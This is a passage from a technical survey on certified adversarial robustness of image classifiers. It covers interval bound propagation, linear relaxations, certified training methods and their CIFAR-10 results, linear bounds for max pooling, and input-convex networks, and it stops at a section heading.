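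For the signal (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1), the filter (1, −1) without padding, and ε = 0.1, the convolution outputs −0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, each with radius 0.2. After the ReLU, the intervals are [0, 0], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.5]. If the next layer adds the three values, its interval is [0.4, 1.2], but the true range is [0.6, 1.0]. The last two outputs, $x_2 - x_3$ and $x_3 - x_4$, stay positive throughout the ball, so $x_3$ cancels from their sum. Reaching 1.2 would require $x_3$ to be 0.3 in one window and 0.5 in the other.

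Interval bounds ignore the dependence between units that share an input. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero, but each term has the interval [0, 1], so the difference gets [−1, 1]. A method that bounds each unit by linear functions of $x$ avoids this error because both units equal $x$ on this range, and $x - x = 0$.

These errors can make a proof fail even when the network is robust. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives an example of a small network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The rival score minus the correct score never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust, but the interval upper bound on this difference is 0.6, and a proof needs a bound below 0.

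### The triangle relaxation and the dual network

Linear bounds are exact for a unit that stays active or inactive throughout the ball. For an unstable unit, whose input $z$ can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the linear relaxation of the mixed-integer constraints allows any output $h$ that satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of $h$ against $z$, these conditions enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The ReLU follows the two lower edges.

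Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used the triangle to train convolutional networks. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the worst attack into a linear program, but solving one for every training image and rival class would take far too long. They avoided needing a solver by using the dual, where any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the margin.

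Wong and Kolter showed that the allowed solutions of this dual follow the equations of a second network, almost identical to the backward pass that computes gradients. There is one free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable unit, and they fixed it at $s = u/(u - l)$. This choice places the unit between two parallel lines:

$$s z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; s(z - l).$$

The backward pass starts from the margin and works towards the input. When it reaches an unstable unit whose output enters the margin with coefficient $q$, it substitutes the lower line if $q$ is positive and the upper line if $q$ is negative. At the input, only a linear score $a \cdot x + \beta$ and a correction remain:

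$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; a \cdot x + \beta - \varepsilon\|a\|_1 - \sum_{j:\,q_j < 0} |q_j|\, s_j\, |l_j|.$$

The first three terms are the exact worst score of a linear classifier with weights $a$. The sum over unstable units with negative coefficients accounts for the offset between the parallel lines. The method finds $l$ and $u$ for each hidden unit by running the same calculation with that unit in place of the margin, starting from the first layer.

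Fixing the free numbers in advance can make the bound looser than the linear program's. For $f(x) = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$ at $x = 0$, the linear program certifies the exact radius of 1.5, while the parallel lines certify about 1.26. Intervals also certify 1.5, because for ε above 1 the first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most ε − 1, so the score stays positive until ε reaches 1.5.

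On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a network with two stride-2 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. No attack with ε = 0.1 can raise its test error above 5.82% (given as less than 5.8% in the paper's abstract). The best earlier bound, from Raghunathan and colleagues, was 35%. Tjeng and colleagues later computed the exact error, which was 1.44 percentage points lower than Wong and Kolter's bound. With ordinary training, the same network had a useless error bound of 100%.

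The guarantee increased the network's error on unaltered images from 1.07% to 1.80% on MNIST and from 9.36% to 21.73% on Fashion-MNIST. Training was also slow, because the bounds need a separate pass for every input value and every unstable unit. Training the MNIST network for 100 epochs took about five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

Wong and Kolter also proposed using the certificate to detect attacks on new images whose correct labels are unknown. If an attacker changes the network's answer by moving a correctly classified image by at most ε, the ε-ball around the altered image contains the original, which the network classifies differently, so no valid certificate can exist for the altered image. A system that rejects every uncertified input would catch all such attacks, but it would also reject some harmless images.

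### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Interval training has usually certified more robustness than training with tighter bounds, even though a tighter bound estimates the worst-case loss more accurately. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, for instance, the certified robust error of Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network was less than a third of what Wong and colleagues achieved with their relaxation.

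Jovanović and colleagues investigated this paradox in 2022 and found that tighter relaxations create harder optimisation problems. Training follows the gradient of the bound. In the dual bound, the slope $s$ of every unstable unit depends on $l$ and $u$, which depend on the weights of all earlier layers, so a small change in the weights can alter the bound in many ways at once. Some tighter methods also switch from one line to another when $l$ and $u$ cross a threshold, which makes the bound jump. The interval bound is comparatively smooth and continuous.

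Interval training also favors weights for which the intervals lose little precision, so the bound, like the gradient certificate, is much tighter for networks trained with it. Mao and colleagues measured this effect with a ratio they call tightness, the width of the best possible interval for an output divided by the width of the interval that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and 0.1 means that its intervals are ten times as wide as necessary.

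### When intervals are exact

For deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, the ratio has a formula. With two layers, the best possible radii and the IBP radii are

$$|W_2 W_1|\,r \qquad \text{and} \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,r.$$

The first expression multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. The second takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ both have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), their product doubles each input without mixing them. For inputs of radius ε, the outputs have a true radius of 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε.

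The two expressions agree for every input box exactly when the contributions of different hidden units don't cancel. Hidden unit $k$ contributes the product $W_{2,ik}W_{1,kj}$ to the path from input $j$ to output $i$, so for each pair of input and output, all the non-zero products must have the same sign. Networks with only non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but Mao and colleagues show that others can too.

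The condition is very restrictive if no weight is zero. Each entry of $W_2W_1$ must then have the same sign as the product of the two weights that connect its input to its output through any one hidden unit. That sign is a sign for the output times a sign for the input, so one row and one column determine all the other signs. For a network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs are free, which is 19 of 100 when $d = 10$. Any two outputs must respond to the inputs with the same pattern of signs or with exactly opposite patterns. For example, a classifier could not have one class whose score rises with brightness at the top and left of an image and another whose score rises with brightness at the top and right, if brightness everywhere else lowers each score.

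Random weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with Gaussian weights and $d$ hidden units, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the expected widths is close to $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$. With 500 hidden units, the ratio is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. The ratio shrinks exponentially with depth, and six layers with at least 500 units in each hidden layer give intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. Scaling the weights does not help, because it changes both widths by the same factor.

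As ε grew in experiments with a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, tightness rose to 0.98 under training with interval bound propagation (IBP) but barely changed under PGD training. Mao and colleagues compute tightness for ReLU networks using the activation pattern at the input, which is exact only for sufficiently small balls around that input. On a small MNIST network, this approximation differed from an exact mixed-integer calculation by at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and by 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

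### What the relaxations cannot prove

Training cannot remove every limit of interval analysis. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved two impossibility theorems in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. The first states that for any network, of any depth, that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

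Their second theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, 2 apart from one another, that no such network, however wide, can provably classify with robust radius α using interval analysis. The number of points is at most proportional to 1/α. The balls of radius α around the points do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists.

These theorems are compatible with a 2020 result of Baader and colleagues, which Mao and colleagues cite, that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function while keeping their interval bounds as precise as desired. Baader and colleagues construct a network to suit a given function and tolerance. In the three-point theorem, the network is fixed first, and the statement is then chosen to require more precision than the network's intervals provide. The second theorem allows any choice of weights but only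 one hidden layer, so a network that avoids the problem has to be deeper.

The triangle relaxation can be exact where interval bounds are not. For example, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a maximum of 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 1 for each term, and therefore 2 for the sum. The triangle relaxation bounds the terms from above by $(x + 1)/2$ and $(1 - x)/2$, which add up to 1.

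*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) showed that relaxations tighter than intervals can exactly analyze a larger class of one-input functions. But no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact bounds on every box under the triangle relaxation. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to reach $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 for the maximum, and intervals give 2. Relaxations that treat several units together can be tighter.

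Certifying an image requires only a positive lower bound on the margin, so a loose bound can suffice when the margin is large. The theorems therefore do not establish how much accuracy a certified classifier must lose on real images.

### CNN7 and losses that combine attacks with intervals

Most research on interval training uses the CNN7 architecture. It has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and reduces the image size with strided convolutions instead of max pooling, whose bounds need separate treatment. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using statistics from the training data, precedes each ReLU. After training, this rescaling is affine, so it can become part of the preceding layer without loosening the intervals.

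Mao and colleagues found some support for using seven layers when they trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised certified accuracy from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR, a method that combines intervals with attacks.

Ordinary interval training substitutes the lower bounds on the margins into the classification loss. If $\underline{m}_j$ is the lower bound on the correct score minus the score of class $j$, the loss is

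$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

The intervals of an untrained network would be so wide that this loss would give little guidance, so training usually starts from specially scaled weights and gradually raises ε from zero to its full value.

The resulting networks are easy to certify but inaccurate. Since about 2022, the leading methods have instead combined intervals with PGD, which underestimates the worst loss while intervals overestimate it. SABR, from Müller and colleagues, runs PGD to find a damaging point and passes a small box around that point through the network. The box has radius λε and lies inside the original ball. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary interval training, and at λ = 0 it is adversarial training. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

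$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier provides the proof after training by combining linear bounds with the case-splitting of a mixed-integer solver. It can take ten minutes or more per image, which is too slow to use during training.

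A stronger verifier makes it possible to train with looser intervals. The table shows Mao and colleagues' results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
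| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, SABR's intervals are more than five times as wide as the exact ones, yet it beats IBP on both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR also needs nearly exact intervals, and its certified accuracy is almost the same as IBP's.

### Learning from an uncertified teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both use a CNN7 trained with PGD as the teacher. Such teachers are accurate and hard to attack but almost impossible to certify. One had 88.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.26% under AutoAttack at 2/255, but a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

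*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the inputs to its last layer. The method computes an interval for each of the student's features and shrinks it towards the feature's value under a PGD attack. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the unaltered image to the farther end of the shrunken interval. CC-Dist adds this penalty to the loss of CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the attacked margins with their interval bounds before computing the loss.

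In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduce AD-CERT, which uses a teacher but does not apply it to the interval bounds. AD-CERT replaces the PGD part of MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. Ordinary adversarial training can always lower its loss by enlarging the margin, whereas the teacher's probabilities provide a finite target. For example, if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target difference between their scores is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they do not isolate the effect.

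### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The table combines the results for these methods with those from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the older methods. All the networks are CNN7s of standard width. De Palma's figures are averages over four or six training runs. Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations for each retuned method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. "Undecided" is the share of test images that AutoAttack fails to break and the verifier fails to certify.

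| ε | Method | Results from | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% | – | 55.99% | – |
| 2/255 | SABR | De Palma | 79.38% | 68.25% | 63.54% | 4.71% |
| 2/255 | SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% | – | 64.44% | – |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | De Palma | 79.87% | 68.71% | 63.21% | 5.50% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | – | 64.54% | – |
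| 2/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31% |
| 8/255 | IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | – | 35.35% | – |
| 8/255 | SABR | De Palma | 52.34% | 36.03% | 35.16% | 0.87% |
| 8/255 | SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 54.93% | – | 34.96% | – |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | De Palma | 54.22% | 36.09% | 35.06% | 1.03% |
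| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 54.18% | – | 35.27% | – |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85% |

At 2/255, between 3% and 6% of the test images remain undecided, and the ranking could depend on them. CC-Dist certifies fewer images than AD-CERT, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 70.62%, compared with at most 68.39% for AD-CERT.

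At 8/255, the verifier and the attack together determine whether the network is robust on about 99% of the images. A perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 percentage points to AD-CERT's certified accuracy, so any larger gain has to come from better networks. The PGD-trained teacher has 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any certified network in the table, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere below 42%.

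On MNIST at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of the test images, so its error under attack is at most 1.47%. That is about a quarter of Wong and Kolter's 2018 bound.

### Doubts about the comparisons

Kaulen and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons between methods are unreliable. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, but papers normally report one configuration, often chosen to beat earlier results. A method can look better merely because its reported configuration is at a different point on the trade-off or received more tuning.

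Instead, they searched for the whole set of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, where improving one lowers the other. An automated search tried 300 configurations for each method and benchmark. Older methods improved considerably. Retuning CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals in the hidden layers with linear bounds at the output, raised its clean accuracy at 2/255 from 71.52% to 76.78% and its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%.

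At 8/255, the retuned methods differed little, and plain IBP was among the best choices for users who put clean accuracy first. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. Their study did not include CC-Dist or AD-CERT, but the newer results do not clearly contradict that conclusion. AD-CERT certifies 0.49 percentage points more than retuned IBP at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues do not count differences of up to 0.5 points as significant, because repeated training runs vary by about that much. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, retuned IBP certifies 94.00% and AD-CERT 93.98%.

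CC-Dist's results depend strongly on the training setup. When Melis and colleagues trained it at 2/255 with the teacher and settings they had used for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, nearly five percentage points lower than De Palma reported. AD-CERT reached 65.20% under the same conditions. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might reduce the gap. De Palma's own figures are the fairer measure of CC-Dist. Compared with those, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.65 points higher and its clean accuracy is 2.38 points lower.

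Researchers also commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the reported accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main study to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and in almost all cases at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but it is consistent with test-set tuning having inflated the original results.

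Better tuning may not be enough at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet, which has a small ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant by design, certifies 40.39% of the images there.

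## Max pooling in verified convolutional networks

Unlike CNN7, many convolutional networks contain pooling layers, which usually work on 2-by-2 windows of each feature map. Average pooling is linear, so a verifier does not need to approximate it. A method that carries linear bounds backwards through the network turns a coefficient $q$ on a window's mean into $q/4$ on each of the four values, which is exact. One can also merge the pooling layer with the following convolution before verification.

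Max pooling is not linear, so the verifier has to bound it above and below with linear functions, as it does for an unstable ReLU. A ReLU has only one input, so its bounds are straight lines. The maximum of a 2-by-2 window depends on four values that can all change at once, so the verifier has to choose bounds in four variables.

With interval bounds, the output of max pooling lies between the highest of the inputs' lower limits and the highest of their upper limits. No narrower interval is valid if the inputs vary independently. But the interval doesn't record which input produced the maximum, so bounds in later layers can be looser than necessary. Suppose that $a$ lies between 0 and 1, $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the next layer computes $\max(a, b) - b$. This difference always lies between 0 and 0.5, but intervals only show that it lies between −1 and 1.

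### Linear bounds for the larger of two values

Either input is a lower bound on the maximum. Here $b$ is the better choice because its range has the higher midpoint. At the centre of the box, where $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, this bound equals the true maximum of 1.

A linear function is an upper bound on the maximum throughout the box if it is at least as large as the maximum at every corner. This follows because the maximum is convex. Every point in the box is a weighted average of the corners, and the maximum at that point is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. The linear function's value there is exactly that weighted average of its own corner values, so it is at least as large as the maximum. Two inputs give four corners to check, and a 2-by-2 window gives 16.

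The constant 1.5 is a valid upper bound, but at the centre it is 0.5 too high. The function $0.5a + b$ is better there:

| Function | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | Centre (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $b$ (lower bound) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 (upper bound) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $0.5a + b$ (upper bound) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

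Any linear upper bound must be at least 1.25 at the centre, because the centre is halfway between the corners (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.5), where the bound must be at least 1 and 1.5 respectively.

For $\max(a, b) - b$, the lower bound gives $b - b = 0$ and the upper bound gives $0.5a + b - b = 0.5a$, which is at most 0.5. The linear bounds recover the exact range.

### CNN-Cert, Ti-Lin and MaxLin

Three verifiers for convolutional networks differ mainly in the upper bound they use for max pooling. In the formulas below, input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$.

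Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Cert*, use all the inputs in a window:

$$\gamma + \sum_i \frac{u_i - \gamma}{u_i - l_i}(x_i - l_i).$$

They choose γ so that the coefficients add up to 1, if that value lies between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Otherwise they use the nearer of those two limits. When the input ranges overlap, the bound equals the true maximum wherever one input is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits. With two inputs, writing the maximum as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and applying the triangle relaxation gives the same bound. In the example, this bound is $0.25a + 0.75b + 0.375$.

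Ti-Lin, from Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, uses at most two inputs. Number the inputs so that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the highest upper limits, and let $c$ be the third-highest of all the limits, upper and lower. Unless one input is always the largest, the bound is

$$c + \frac{u_1 - c}{u_1 - l_1}(x_1 - l_1) + \frac{u_2 - c}{u_2 - l_2}(x_2 - l_2).$$

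In the example, $c$ is 0.5 and the formula gives $0.5a + b$. The paper proves that this choice is "neuron-wise tightest", meaning it leaves the smallest volume between the bound and the max function over the box of inputs. A linear function's average over a box is its value at the centre, so the tightest upper bound in this sense is the one with the lowest value there.

CNN-Cert's bound also reaches the minimum of 1.25 in the two-input example, but it can be looser in larger windows. If four inputs all lie between 0 and 1, its bound is their mean plus 0.75, which is 1.25 at the centre, while Ti-Lin's bound is the constant 1.

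MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses only the input with the highest upper limit:

$$u_2 + \frac{u_1 - u_2}{u_1 - l_1}(x_1 - l_1).$$

In the example, this is $0.5b + 0.75$. If one input is always the largest, MaxLin and Ti-Lin both use that input, which is exact. They also use the same lower bound, the input whose range has the highest midpoint.

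When no input is always the largest, both upper bounds equal $(u_1 + u_2)/2$ at the centre, so MaxLin's bound is neuron-wise tightest too. They differ in how high they rise elsewhere:

| Method | Upper bound in the example | At the centre | Highest value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | $0.25a + 0.75b + 0.375$ | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Ti-Lin | $0.5a + b$ | 1.25 | 2 |
| MaxLin | $0.5b + 0.75$ | 1.25 | 1.5 |

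MaxLin's bound never exceeds $u_1$, the highest value the maximum can reach. This matters because a certificate depends on the bound's worst value in the ball, while volume measures only its average.

Xiao and colleagues justify MaxLin with a different criterion. They call a bound "block-wise tightest" if it leaves the smallest volume after the verifier combines the pooling layer with the activation layer before it. They prove that MaxLin's upper bound has this property when the pooling follows ReLUs and the verifier uses the upper edge of the triangle as each ReLU's upper bound. Ti-Lin's bound is equally tight by this criterion if the verifier has the exact range of every ReLU's output, because that edge maps the centre of the input range to the centre of the output range. In their test on randomly generated blocks, however, MaxLin left the smallest volume of the five methods compared.

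No single linear upper bound is best for every network. If a later layer computes $\max(a, b) - a - b$, its true maximum is 0. Ti-Lin's bound gives 0, CNN-Cert's gives 0.25 and MaxLin's gives 0.5. In this example, CNN-Cert's bound is the average of the other two, and the lower of the Ti-Lin and MaxLin bounds at each point is the tightest concave upper bound. A verifier that kept both would lose less precision, but these methods substitute only one linear function for each maximum.

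### Certified radii and run times

To find a certified radius, all three methods test a value of ε, then raise it if the proof succeeds or lower it if the proof fails. They recompute the bounds on the hidden units for each test because the bounds depend on ε. MaxLin repeats the test 15 times.

Xiao and colleagues ran the three pooling bounds inside the CNN-Cert program and kept everything else the same. The table shows the average ℓ∞ radius for ten random test images per network and the average run time per image. LeNet is a small convolutional network based on a 1998 design. Tiny ImageNet has 64-by-64 colour images in 200 classes.

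| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | Minutes, CNN-Cert | Minutes, MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | 0.0120 | 0.0186 | 0.0209 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.0132 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 | 1.76 | 1.37 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 | 8.44 | 7.82 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.0085 | 0.0122 | 0.0167 | 26.51 | 22.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 0.00108 | 0.00129 | 0.00147 | 3.09 | 2.94 |
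| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 184.94 | 185.81 |

The abstract's "up to 110.60%" improvement is MaxLin's gain over CNN-Cert, the oldest of the three methods, on the five-layer MNIST network. MaxLin's radius is 49% larger than Ti-Lin's on the same network, 14% to 21% larger on the CIFAR-10 networks, and 4% larger on Tiny ImageNet.

The Ti-Lin paper claims an even larger gain over CNN-Cert, 253.54% in the abstract but 235.54% in the text. In the MaxLin comparison, Ti-Lin's ℓ∞ radii were at most 60% larger than CNN-Cert's, although the two papers may have used different networks.

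Xiao and colleagues also compared MaxLin with two verifiers in another program, ERAN. DeepPoly uses a simpler bound, and 3DCertify searches a set of candidate planes for the best one. MaxLin's radii were 14% to 62% larger than DeepPoly's, at similar speed. On most of these networks, its main advantage over 3DCertify was speed. Its radius was 40% larger than 3DCertify's on one small MNIST network, but at most about 6% larger on the other ten, and 1.4% smaller on a LeNet with sigmoid units. MaxLin was 5.13 times as fast on that LeNet, the largest speed-up in the paper.

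All the certified radii are small in absolute terms. The largest MNIST radius in the table is about a quarter of 0.1, the smaller of the two usual values of ε. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.00147 is less than half the smallest possible change in pixel value in an 8-bit image. A better pooling bound can double a certified radius and still leave it far below the radii targeted in certified training.

### Networks without max pooling

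CNN7 downsamples with strided convolutions, which are linear, so the ReLUs are the only nonlinearities to bound. Interval training could handle max pooling easily, but the verifier that runs after training would have to choose linear bounds for every pooling window and might also have to split cases by which input is largest.

Image classifiers in general have also moved away from max pooling. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret, 2022) contrasts AlexNet and VGG, which have several max pooling layers, with many later ResNets, which have one. It cites a 2015 argument that strided convolutions followed by ReLUs do the same job more simply and flexibly.

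The replacement does not compute the same function. ReLUs can compute the maximum of two inputs exactly in one layer, and of four inputs in two layers by taking maxima in pairs. Matoba and colleagues studied approximations without that last step. For four inputs between 0 and 1, the best combination of a constant and the maxima of all groups of three has a worst-case error of 1/8. Adding the individual inputs and the maxima of all pairs reduces this to 1/16. They conclude that the difference matters most when the largest value in a window is much larger than the others, which they infer is uncommon in natural images.

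### Does max pooling make a network more robust?

Boopathy and colleagues compared a LeNet for MNIST with a version that applies the same convolutions without pooling. They averaged their results over ten images, each with one randomly chosen rival class.

| LeNet on MNIST | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Size of successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| With max pooling | 0.0120 | 0.1705 |
| Without pooling | 0.0273 | 0.1240 |

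With max pooling, the average distance to the rival class is at least 0.0120, from the certificate, and at most 0.1705, from the attack. Without pooling, the corresponding bounds are 0.0273 and 0.1240. The second range lies inside the first, so either network could be more robust.

Much of the difference between the certificates probably comes from the pooling bound. MaxLin certified 0.0209 on what appears to be the same pooled LeNet, more than halfway from 0.0120 to 0.0273.

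Matoba and colleagues suspected that max pooling improves robustness, reasoning that an attacker can change its output only through the largest value. They trained a ResNet with four max pooling layers on CIFAR-10, along with three variants. One variant used a strided convolution in place of each max pooling layer and the convolution before it, if there was one. The other two replaced each pooling layer with a convolution, one using 1-by-1 filters and the other using larger filters. They then attacked all four networks with the one-step gradient-sign method and averaged the accuracies over three training runs.

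| Network | Parameters | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 4.7 million | 94.49% | 89.99% | 62.00% | 48.00% |
| Strided convolution | 4.9 million | 89.22% | 83.89% | 54.93% | 38.89% |
| 1-by-1 filters | 5.3 million | 87.46% | 82.00% | 49.58% | 33.79% |
| Larger filters | 10.2 million | 93.37% | 88.72% | 62.66% | 48.43% |

At ε = 0.1, the network with max pooling is 7.1 percentage points more accurate than the strided one, but it is already 5.3 points more accurate without an attack. The attack lowers accuracy by 32.5 points with max pooling and by 34.3 points with strides. It lowers the accuracy of the network with larger filters by only 30.7 points, although that network has more than twice as many parameters as the original. In a similar experiment with a LeNet on CIFAR-10, the strided version was slightly more accurate at ε = 0.1 (46.02%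 against 45.56%), despite being less accurate on unaltered images.

A one-step attack is also weak evidence because, as with a single filter and global max pooling, the gradient passes only through the largest value in each window. One step can therefore miss another value that is nearly as large. An attack with many steps can lower that second value once it becomes the largest, so it would give a fairer comparison.

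The paper's network with max pooling still classifies 98.34% of MNIST images correctly at ε = 1, which suggests a further problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size can turn any image into any other, so either the inputs were scaled differently or the attack was failing badly.

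## Networks that are convex in their input

ReLU and max pooling are convex, but most networks built from them are not, because later layers subtract some hidden units' outputs from others. Such a network can have many local minima, so a gradient attack may stop at one that is not the global minimum, and a verifier must either search for the global minimum or compute only a bound on it. An input-convex neural network never subtracts a hidden unit's output, which keeps its score convex in the input at any depth.

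### Keeping every layer convex

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, introduced the architecture. Each hidden layer computes

$$z_{k+1} = \sigma(W_k z_k + S_k x + b_k),$$

where $x$ is the input, $z_k$ is the previous layer's output and σ is the activation function. The first layer sees only the input, so it has no $W_0$ term. From the second layer on, every entry of $W_k$ must be non-negative, and σ must be convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU and max pooling are. The biases $b_k$ and the weights $S_k$, which connect the input directly to each layer, may have any sign.

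The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer applies σ, which is convex and non-decreasing, to an affine function of $x$, so its outputs are convex. Each later layer takes a sum of the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, adds the affine term $S_k x + b_k$, and applies σ, and all three steps preserve convexity. With negative weights, convexity can fail as early as the second layer. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ add up to $|x|$, so a second-layer ReLU unit that gives both a weight of −1 and has a bias of 1 outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - |x|)$, a non-convex bump around zero.

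A convolution is an affine layer, so it keeps the network convex if its filter has no negative weights, though the first convolution can have any weights. Average pooling, strides and residual connections also keep the network convex. Average pooling is a convolution with equal positive weights, a stride drops some of the outputs, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output.

The sign constraint limits what the later filters can detect. The filter (1, −1), which responds to edges, can act only on the input, and every deeper filter is a kind of blur. Amos and colleagues called the constraint somewhat restrictive but argued that the unconstrained connections from the input leave the network with substantial power.

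Training can enforce the constraint by setting negative weights to zero after every update. Choosing the initial weights is harder, because standard schemes draw them with mean zero so that contributions to a unit roughly cancel, while the contributions of ReLU outputs with non-negative weights can only add up. *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) derives a scheme for non-negative weights, but only for networks without skip connections.

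### One class to protect

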